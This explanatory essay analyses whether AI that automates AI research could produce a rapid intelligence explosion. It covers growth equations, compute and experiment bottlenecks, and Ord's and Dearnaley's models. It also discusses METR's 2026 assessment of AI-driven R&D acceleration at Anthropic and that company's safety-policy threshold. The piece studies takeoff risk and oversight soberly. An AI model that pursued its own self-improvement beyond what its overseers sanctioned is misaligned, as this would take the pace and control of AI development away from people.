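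Dearnaley agreed that cheap, fast, human-level AI would transform the world, but doubted that the transformation would keep accelerating. Adding copies eventually exhausts the available resources, and the time light takes to travel between atoms limits how fast each copy can run. He also argued that a new design wouldn't remove the difficulty, because a cleverer mind still needs to learn from knowledge that equally clever minds have produced. He guessed that costs would be between k² and k³ times as high for minds k times as clever.

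These limits may matter eventually, but a very large jump could come first. Ordinary diminishing returns don't refute the case for speed either, since human research also has them. If people would build much better AI by 2100 despite diminishing returns, minds that do the same work faster would build it sooner.

A more immediate obstacle is that research includes a lot of waiting. In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as the remaining parts allow. If thinking takes up a share p of a project and becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes

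S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which researchers spend 80 thinking and 20 waiting for experiments. If they think 100 times faster, the thinking takes 0.8 days, but the experiments still take 20. The project now takes 20.8 days, so it is only 4.8 times faster.

| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking 10,000 times faster |
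|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20.0 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 99.0 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |

If a fifth of a research project is spent waiting, thinking 10,000 times faster saves little more time than thinking 100 times faster. At the higher speed, the thinking in a 50-year project would take a day and a half, but the whole project would still take about ten years. Finishing in six months would require more than 99% of the original work to be thinking. That may be true of pure mathematics, but it is hard to believe of most sciences.

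Fast thinkers could, however, reduce the waiting by analysing each result more thoroughly, planning fewer experiments, and running more of them side by side. If they cut the waiting in the 100-day project from 20 days to five, the speedup would rise from 4.8 to about 17. How much they could cut depends on how well they understand the subject, because thinking alone can't settle questions that the existing evidence leaves open.

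### When the experiments need chips too

Much of AI research consists of training runs, so limited computing power holds it back just as slow experiments would. To test an idea for a better training method, a researcher has to train models with and without it, often several times. If a company's chips are already busy and its AI researchers start producing 100 times as many ideas, most of the ideas will have to wait. The researchers can choose the most promising ones, but the chips will still complete the same number of runs each week.

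AI researchers also need chips to run on. If the company takes half the chips from its experiments for this, the 20 days of waiting become 40, and the speedup falls from 4.8 to about 2.5. The company may do better with fewer AI researchers and more experiments.

In this respect, AI research differs from biology. A chip that speeds up all computation tenfold shortens the training runs as well as the thinking, so the whole computational part of the project goes ten times faster. A chip that only writes text faster leaves the training runs as slow as before, and neither chip makes cells grow faster. A minimum waiting time matters especially for a runaway process. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth can't shoot up to infinity unless the time for each round of improvement approaches zero.

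### When more thinking becomes better thinking

More computation lets a model solve problems it otherwise couldn't when those problems break down into steps the model can take and there is a way to check which steps worked. GPT-6 Astra's solutions to Erdős problems are an example. Its parameters were fixed, but it did something new because it had enough time and Lean to catch its mistakes.

Extra computation helps little when the model keeps making the same mistake and nothing exposes it, when the answer depends on a fact nobody has observed, or when the model can't take a necessary step at all, as with the dog.

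Unlike a dog, a person with enough paper and patience could carry out any computer program by hand, even one far more intelligent than that person. It would be extremely slow, and someone would still have to find the program first. But people do find better programs, and they have already invented LLMs and improved them many times while working at ordinary human speed.

This creates a difficulty for the imitation argument, which accepts that an LLM may become as able as people. If that includes the people who do AI research, the model could help to rewire itself, which Vinge's dog couldn't do. For example, it could spend hours on problems with checkable answers, then train a successor to find those answers in minutes, much as AlphaGo Zero trained its network on the results of its own searches. With faster hardware, it could complete more of these rounds in a year. So step 4 is right about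 a fixed model that only repeats its work more quickly, but it doesn't rule out a takeoff driven by models that do research faster than people but are no cleverer.

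## What does a takeoff need from each generation of AI?

According to step 5 of the imitation argument, a takeoff needs each generation of AI to be more capable than the last. But in most economic models of takeoff, a generation that is no more capable can keep the process going if it is cheaper to run. The process can also stall after a more capable generation if the next improvement is too hard to find.

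### When growth speeds up

Many of these models come down to one equation, which Ord takes as his starting point:

Ȧ = kA^r

Here A is a measure of AI's capability, Ȧ is the rate at which A rises, and k is a constant. If r = 1, doubling A doubles Ȧ, so A grows by a steady percentage, like savings at a fixed rate of interest. As A grows, that percentage falls if r is below 1 and rises if r is above 1.

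Suppose that k = 1 and A starts at 1. When r isn't 1, the solution is

A(t) = (1 + (1 − r)t)^(1/(1 − r))

| Time | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

At time 1 the three curves are still too close to distinguish with a rough measurement. With r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into five units of time. The curve therefore has a vertical asymptote, meaning that it rises without limit as it approaches a particular date.

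Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. Something would stop the process first, so the important question is how far a real system would follow the curve before then.

### Where r comes from

The economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 that technology improves through the work of researchers, but that ideas get harder to find as it advances. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth theory. Its central equation is

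Ȧ = δL^λ A^(1 − β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work. If λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β = 0.5, then once technology has improved fourfold, the same researchers produce half the percentage growth they did before.

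With a fixed number of researchers, growth therefore keeps slowing. Humanity has avoided this because its population has grown. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that growth over the last million years was roughly proportional to population. Better technology supported more people, who improved technology further.

AI could do the same much faster, because a more efficient program lets the same chips run more copies. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Tom Davidson and colleagues model AI that does research as well as a person, and let A measure its efficiency, the work it does per unit of computation. If C is the available computing power, the amount of AI labour is L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

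Ȧ = δC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

With a fixed stock of chips, this is the first equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if the extra labour more than makes up for the growing difficulty of research.

An r above 1 doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then r = 1.1, and each doubling of efficiency takes only 7% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the asymptote is about 15 years away. If λ = 1 and β = 0.5, then r = 1.5 and the asymptote is 3.4 years away.

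### How large are the returns?

Most researchers estimate the ratio λ/β, which they often also call r. It exceeds 1 exactly when Ord's exponent does, but the numbers differ. In the example where the exponent is 1.1, the ratio is 1.2. The ratio is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. At 1.2, doubling the effort makes AI about 2.3 times as efficient, so the same chips supply more than enough labour for the next doubling.

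Researchers estimate the ratio by comparing how quickly software has improved with how quickly the research behind it has grown. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson did this in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Davidson and Tom Houlden used data on computer vision in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), and Ege Erdil and colleagues used computer chess in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill covered several fields in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Tadepalli collects these estimates and adds one of his own in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

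| Source | Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

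Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. Tadepalli's estimate is the most relevant to how many AI researchers a company could run, because it mainly measures the computation a trained language model needs to reach a fixed score. Davidson's estimates with Eth and with Houlden use training efficiency instead. He estimates that AI's efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, so the ratio is barely above 1.

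In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) work out what Ho and Whitfill's estimates would mean once AI does all AI research. If the ratio stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and no other bottleneck emerged, AI progress would become ten times faster than today within about a year and a half. They acknowledge that the data are limited and the assumptions simplified.

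One reason to distrust the historical ratios is that computing power was growing too. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that better algorithms have depended on ever more compute. If so, some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers, and AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would do worse than the ratios suggest.

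### Can more researchers make up for too few chips?

The derivation of r assumed that research needs only labour. If research also needs experiments, the result depends on how well labour can replace computing power, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose a company keeps the number of chips it uses for experiments fixed while its AI workforce grows, and that labour and chips carry equal weight. At σ = 0.5, a workforce 100 times as large produces 1.98 times as much research, and output never quite doubles, however large the workforce grows. At σ = 2, a workforce 100 times as large produces about 30 times as much, and output has no upper limit.

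In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), the condition for an explosion depends on whether σ is above or below 1. If σ is above 1, λ must still exceed β. If σ is below 1, research effort has an upper limit, and growth can accelerate only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider it fairly implausible that ideas get easier to find, since a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without any help from AI.

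Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from data on staff, salaries and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period. If companies use 2% more computing per employee when computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to salaries, σ is 2. Their estimate was 2.58, which suggests that labour can easily replace computing.

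They then counted experiments differently. Tests at nearly full scale need more computing as the largest models grow, so cheaper computing doesn't necessarily make experiments cheaper. When they allowed for this, their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

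The data aren't enough to tell which estimate is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if that share changed.

The disagreement is about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues chose the design of Chinchilla by extrapolating from much smaller models, so small experiments are sometimes enough. But Chan and colleagues note that some results from small models may be a poor guide to what works at the largest scale. AI researchers might also get better at extrapolating. Whitfill and Wu treat the benefit of small experiments as fixed, but if better AI kept increasing it, researchers would learn more and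 more from experiments run on the same chips. This would loosen the bottleneck, though their data don't show whether it would happen.

### More researchers or better ones?

Ord points out that these equations describe what he calls a "labour explosion", not an intelligence explosion. The variable A is efficiency, so as it rises, the same chips run more copies of an AI that is no more intelligent. He treats this as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and he says that a real model of growing intelligence is still missing.

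Such a model would need a scale for intelligence, and nobody agrees on one. The choice of scale can change r. On the Elo scale used to rate chess players, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. A chess program that gains 400 points every decade improves in a straight line on the Elo scale, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. The same program therefore has r = 0 when measured by Elo and r = 1 when measured by odds. Choosing between these two scales doesn't affect whether growth has a vertical asymptote, because a quantity goes to infinity exactly when its logarithm does.

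The labour explosion is a serious problem for step 5, which requires every generation of AI to be more capable than the last. It starts with AI that can do research as well as people, and the imitation argument accepts that an LLM might become that capable. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at running costs like today's, one leading company's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. The companies now employ thousands. If the returns are high enough, this workforce could grow without any generation being more capable than the last. AI must eventually become more capable for the result to count as superintelligence in Good's sense, but it doesn't have to do so in every generation.

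Tadepalli objects that the standard model treats quantity as a substitute for quality, so that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, a takeoff therefore requires two things to happen quickly enough: AI must become more efficient, and it must take over the remaining human tasks. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks it can't do end up limiting progress. Taking over more tasks without becoming more efficient means the company has to spread the same AI labour more thinly.

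He uses METR's time horizons to measure the automation of research tasks. Assuming that research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. His central estimate for the returns from automation is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, compared with 1.07 for efficiency.

When he varied all the inputs at random within plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 trials. He stresses that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker side in 80% of the trials, which suggests that the main obstacle is the cost of AI labour. The calculation doesn't refute the imitation argument, because it assumes that AI will keep taking over tasks at a steady rate, while the argument's defenders expect LLMs to reach a limit.

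### Why the rounds have to get shorter

All of these equations treat improvement as continuous. In practice, somebody has to design, train and test each new model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this round takes the generation time, and shows that it matters more than the size of the improvements.

If A grows continuously according to Ȧ = A², starting from A = 1, it reaches infinity at time 1. If improvement instead comes in yearly rounds, each adding A² to A, then A is only 2 after one year. It then goes to 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, about 3.3 million. This growth is extremely fast, but A is finite at every date because only finitely many rounds have happened and each added a finite amount.

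To reach infinity by some date, a system must complete infinitely many rounds before it. Ord borrows a simple case from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher. If AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, and then run twice as fast themselves, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. The rounds last 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, which adds up to four. Ord's general result is that growth has a vertical asymptote exactly when two things are true:

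- the generation times add up to a finite total
- the improvements add up to an infinite total.

A takeoff can reach an asymptote only if its generation times add up to a finite total. If the generations last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total grows without limit, so no improvement per generation, however large, can produce an asymptote. If the nth generation lasts 1/n^1.01 instead, the total is about 101, and an improvement of only 1/n in the nth generation is enough.

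Real generation times probably can't approach zero. Ord's examples of rounds range from decades, for a new method of making chips, to seconds, for a change to the software around a model. The shortest rounds soon run out of things to improve if the model itself stays the same. Chan and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs take three months or more. If every generation needed such a run, there could be at most four a year. AI researchers could shorten the wait by training more efficiently or by improving the same model repeatedly in post-training, but nobody knows how much time this could save.

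Experiments outside computers set a firmer minimum on research time. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) models an AI scientist that tests ideas one after another. Greater intelligence helps it choose better ideas but doesn't shorten the tests. An agent that always chose the best available idea finished its research in 9.4 units of time when a test took one unit, and in 902 when a test took 100. The model assumes tests can't run in parallel, so it probably overstates the delay. Luuk accepts that the limit is much weaker in purely digital fields, which include a large part of AI research.

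A minimum generation time rules out a vertical asymptote but not a fast takeoff. If each round doubled A and there were four rounds a year, A would grow 16-fold every year. In the path Ord finds plausible, growth is steady at first, at the pace of human research. It speeds up as AI takes over and the rounds shorten, settles at a much faster steady rate once they can't get any shorter, and finally levels off. He adds that even a simple tenfold speed-up would be dangerous, since each year would bring a decade of progress.

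### What could stop the climb

Ord lists several limits that could end growth. A perfect reasoner would still need experiments and couldn't predict chaotic systems. The solar system has only one star to supply energy. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible AI. The training data may lack information about some subjects, particularly knowledge that people can't easily put into words. The AI that starts the process may also have weaknesses that stop growth before it reaches any of these limits.

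He also discusses fields where nothing can check an answer reliably. Recent progress owes much to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), so even a system with unlimited computing power might not surpass people in these fields. AI could remain worse than people at some kinds of thinking even if its efficiency grew without limit.

An infinite score can be ordinary on some scales. If A measures how long a system works between mistakes on some kind of task, A becomes infinite when the system stops making them. METR's time horizon is somewhat like this, so Ord doubts that it is the right measure for detecting an intelligence explosion.

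If the imitation argument is right about LLMs, it could affect a takeoff in three ways. LLMs' abilities could have a ceiling, each generation could take more resources to build than the last, or the limit could apply to LLMs but not to what they help invent.

### If LLMs have a ceiling

The effect of a ceiling depends on how much of AI research lies beneath it. Suppose that LLMs can never do some of the tasks. If the rest cost nothing, the human staff could concentrate on what remains, and in Tadepalli's model the total research would be at most

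L(1 − a)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here L is the number of human researchers, a is the share of the work that AI can do, and σ now measures how easily more work on one research task makes up for less on another. He uses 0.61 as his main value and 0 as the strictest case. Putting some shares into the formula gives these limits on the total, as a multiple of what the people could do alone:

| Share of the work AI can do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.61 |
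|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 10 | about 370 |
| 99% | 100 | about 134,000 |

If LLMs never get past doing half of the research work, the speed-up is modest even with unlimited chips. If they reach 99%, it could be enormous, though a shortage of chips would probably limit it first. Either way, the speed-up would be temporary, because total research could no longer grow while ideas kept getting harder to find.

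If LLMs could do all of AI research, but no better than the best people, Tadepalli's formula would set no limit, and the labour explosion could go ahead given high enough returns. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic efficiency can accelerate while capability doesn't, for example if capability has a hard ceiling. This also breaks the main feedback loop in their basic model, where AI speeds up research by becoming more capable, but not in Davidson's model, where it does so by becoming cheaper.

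Neither paper applies this to the imitation argument, but it seems clearly to imply that a ceiling at the level of the best researchers would limit how capable AI becomes in a takeoff much more than how fast it gets there. The world could quickly get a vast workforce of expert-level AI, but none that surpasses the best expert in each field. A slightly lower ceiling that left out some essential part of research would limit both capability and speed.

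### If each generation costs more

LLMs could become steadily harder to improve rather than hit a ceiling. In *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM*, Dearnaley argued that a generation k times as able as the last would need k² times as much computation, because its text would have to be written by agents that need more computation to run, and there would have to be more of it. If computing power also grows k-fold with each generation, each one takes k²/k = k times as long as the one before.

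Using his factor of 2.4, and supposing that the first round takes a year, five rounds take more than half a century:

| Round | Length in years | Years since the start | Ability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 9.2 | 13.8 |
| 4 | 13.8 | 23.0 | 33.2 |
| 5 | 33.2 | 56.2 | 79.6 |

Ability here is measured in Dearnaley's units, which are multiples of the computation needed to simulate an average person. The total time has no finite limit, so Ord's condition on generation times is not met. Dearnaley calls this kind of growth subexponential. In the table, it is linear, with ability rising by 1.4 units each year, which corresponds to r = 0 in the growth equation.

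This depends heavily on the assumption about computing power. If hardware and algorithms together make computation H times as plentiful in each round, a round takes k²/H times as long as the last. With k = 2.4, the rounds get longer if H is below 5.76. If H is exactly 5.76, they all take the same time, so growth is exponential. If H is higher, each round is shorter than the last by a constant factor, and Ord's condition holds for as long as that continues. Dearnaley's law therefore sets a rate of improvement that hardware and algorithms would have to exceed for a takeoff, but doesn't rule one out on its own.

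Dearnaley thinks that cleverer AI would at first improve computers so quickly that an extra factor of k² would hardly matter. He expects progress to slow later, when chips approach physical limits and researchers have found the easy improvements to algorithms. He admits that he chose k-fold growth for that stage because it gives an interesting result. On his assumptions, the early part of a takeoff could still be fast, and there would be no fixed ceiling afterwards, but each further step would take longer than the last. It might be fairly easy for the AI to build a cleverer successor but hard to prepare the material to train it.

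Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* estimates that computation increased about 70-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Under the k² law, each model would be about 8.4 times as able as the one before, but these figures don't test the law because no measure of ability exists that could confirm or refute that. OpenAI got the extra computation by spending more money and using more chips. An automated takeoff that relied only on better software would have to achieve the same gains through efficiency.

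### If LLMs help to find something better

A limit on LLMs would matter much less if many fast, human-level systems could design a different kind of AI within months, as one commenter on Dearnaley's post expected.

Another route would keep the LLM but add to its training data. A reader commenting on *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* suggested that human-level AI could build narrow superhuman systems, such as one for formal proofs, and use their output to train a general model. The general model would learn from text that neither people nor earlier LLMs could have written. Dearnaley accepted that his argument fails if a fixed level of general intelligence plus a small set of such narrow abilities is enough for a takeoff.

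A new kind of AI could remove some of Ord's ceilings, but not all of them. It might need less training data or have a better design than any neural network, but it would face the same physical limits and the same need for experiments. If Dearnaley is right, it would also need more and more resources to gain new knowledge. A shortage of chips could delay it too, because it would have to be trained before anyone knew whether it worked.

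The growth equations are a poor guide to when such a discovery would come, because they assume a steady flow of ideas, each slightly harder to find than the last. A new kind of AI may instead depend on one idea that most researchers would never have. In that case, Tadepalli's comparison of Radford with a crowd of students matters. If LLMs can't come up with the idea, adding copies won't help. If they can but rarely do, a million copies could find it very quickly, provided they can recognise it and have the resources to test it.

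How fast and how far the takeoff went would then depend mainly on the new system, and the limits of LLMs would affect only how soon that system arrived. So if LLMs stopped improving before they could do most AI research, that would be good evidence against a takeoff led by LLMs. A later plateau would be much weaker evidence, because LLMs could already be working on their replacement.

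## Is AI speeding up AI research, and is that a takeoff?

AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, according to the most thorough outside check so far. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, most of the staff who worked on it judged that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mainly because it uses AI in its own research. A doubling alone isn't a takeoff, which requires the faster progress to produce AI that speeds up research again, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

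### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR, which made the time-horizon measurements, had staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they were the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

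*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared: benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents, and staff surveys. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR's staff never tried the unreleased models themselves, so they worked entirely from records and interviews.

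Their main conclusion was that on "well-specified tasks", which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3, and the team was not unanimous.

### How a line on a graph shows acceleration

Most of the public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks into one score for each model, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. A common form of it predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

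score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

Here θ is the model's ability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise as ability increases. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If a = 1, a model scores 73% when its ability is one unit above the difficulty and 95% when it is three units above. A statistical program finds the values of θ, d and a that best match all the scores, so models tested on different benchmarks can share a scale. According to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

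To look for acceleration, an analyst plots each model's ability against its date, fits one straight line before a chosen point and another after it, and divides the second slope by the first. METR got a ratio of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform*, a forum post by dprkay (2026), puts the later slope at about 29 points a year, which makes the earlier one about 15. At a ratio of 1.9, Anthropic made nearly as much progress between October 2025 and October 2026 as it would have made in two years at its earlier rate.

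The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. METR found that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

Many of the tests have also become too easy for Anthropic's best models. In the formula, a one-unit gain raises a model's score from 50% to 73% on a benchmark at its own level, but only from 95% to 98% on one that is already easy for it. A few badly written questions could hide that smaller difference. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update on public models later in November, adds in its full title that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

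Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump instead of a steeper line, with the jump coming when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models and progress then continuing at the old rate. Such a jump would be little help in predicting the following year's progress. The unreleased models make this reading much harder to defend, because they stay on the steeper line. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. But dprkay suspects that some of the unreleased models are versions of the same pretrained models as public ones, which would make them less independent as evidence, and finds that a jump plus a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well.

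The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Either way, a doubling at one company isn't evidence of a doubling across the industry.

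### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR's staff guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. If the pace went from 1 to 2, it would have reached only about 1.2 without AI, so AI made it about two-thirds faster.

They were confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thought other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez mentions hiring, new data and a research breakthrough as possible triggers, but says these can't explain why the faster pace has lasted. That claim is less certain than it sounds, because one Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Brinsa reports that the company's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

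The interviews do suggest how AI could have had this effect. One researcher said that turning an idea into working code used to take a day or two, so some experiments never happened. With AI, people now test far more ideas. In informal Slack polls, where staff voted with emoji, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. According to The Indian Express, this was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

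METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Even if the polls were accurate, a researcher who writes code 12 times faster still has to wait for the training run, so research as a whole speeds up by less than 12 times, as Amdahl's law predicts.

So far, AI mostly assists human researchers. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though staff described early signs that this might change soon.

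### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and METR says it removed more than half of the evidence that METR's staff found most informative. The removals affect the 80% figure most, because the public can see an outline of the benchmark data but very little of the reasoning about causes.

Seeing the evidence might not have settled the matter, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety, and that METR acknowledged it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

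Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. His worry is reasonable, but it was also convenient for a company about to sell shares to the public.

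The choice of tasks may be a bigger problem than the secrecy. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and so may exaggerate the real improvement. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works best on these tasks, so a model's scores on them should rise faster than its ability to choose a good research question. Even in programming, work that passes tests may not be good enough to use. According to its *Notes*, METR found in March that the maintainers of software projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests in a popular benchmark.

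Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. But METR also gives reasons it could have underestimated the acceleration. In its summary, which uncutnews.ch published in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR mentions signs that some growth rates have recently risen further, and that the index has sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects.

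### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for a doubling in the rate of AI progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes its two conditions. The company must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI rather than from extra computing or other inputs.

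In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, it was less sure in the private version of the report. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR staff agreed in a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

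Anthropic still found no sustained doubling in September. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the safety document that comes with the model), and one of 1.7 in the system card for Haiku 5.5. METR said its own figure was higher than 1.7 because it included newer, unreleased models. The two organisations were therefore using much the same measure, and disagreed mainly because METR had later data.

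Within a week of METR's report, Anthropic declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a 10 November stock-market filing in which the company says it based this decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen in current models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest public model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold. These statements are compatible because the policy counts expected as well as observed progress. McCandlish had also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace.

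### The companies' figures

Some of the companies' own figures sound far more dramatic. In June, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI, but added that this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". It also said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged. In a test of how much each new model can speed up training code, the speedup grew from about threefold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. Tom's Hardware describes all of these figures as self-reported and unaudited.

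In a note that other METR staff dispute, Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) argued that eight times as much code still implies a large gain. Assuming that the new code was as good as the old, Kwa calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's output. The estimate depends on how much of research is coding. In a simple model, output is (code)^a × (other work)^(1 − a), so an eightfold rise in code doubles output if a is one third (8^(1/3) = 2) but raises it by only about 23% if a is one tenth. If the new code is wordier or worse than the old, the gain is even smaller.

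People outside the AI companies tend to give lower estimates of their own gains. In a survey by METR (2026), published in May, participants reported a median speed-up of 3, but said that AI had raised the *value* of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR expected this difference, because someone who works faster often does more tasks that weren't worth doing before.

Anthropic also estimates how much of its research Claude "leads" under human supervision. Using its own models as raters, it put the share at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August, when the share of tasks that AI did fully autonomously was zero. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to automating all of it by the end of the year.

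OpenAI's data give a more sober picture. In a September guest post on an economics blog, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam found that OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86% of the time on research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. They completed tasks of about 15 minutes unaided 80% of the time, and that task length was no greater in July than over the first seven months of the year as a whole. On METR's test tasks, the corresponding length for Claude Mythos Preview was three hours, 12 times as long.

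Naam admits that the two sets of tasks aren't comparable. Real research tasks are messier, and a busy engineer may step in to save time when the model would eventually have succeeded. But his comparison is a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as a measure of how long a model can work unsupervised in a laboratory.

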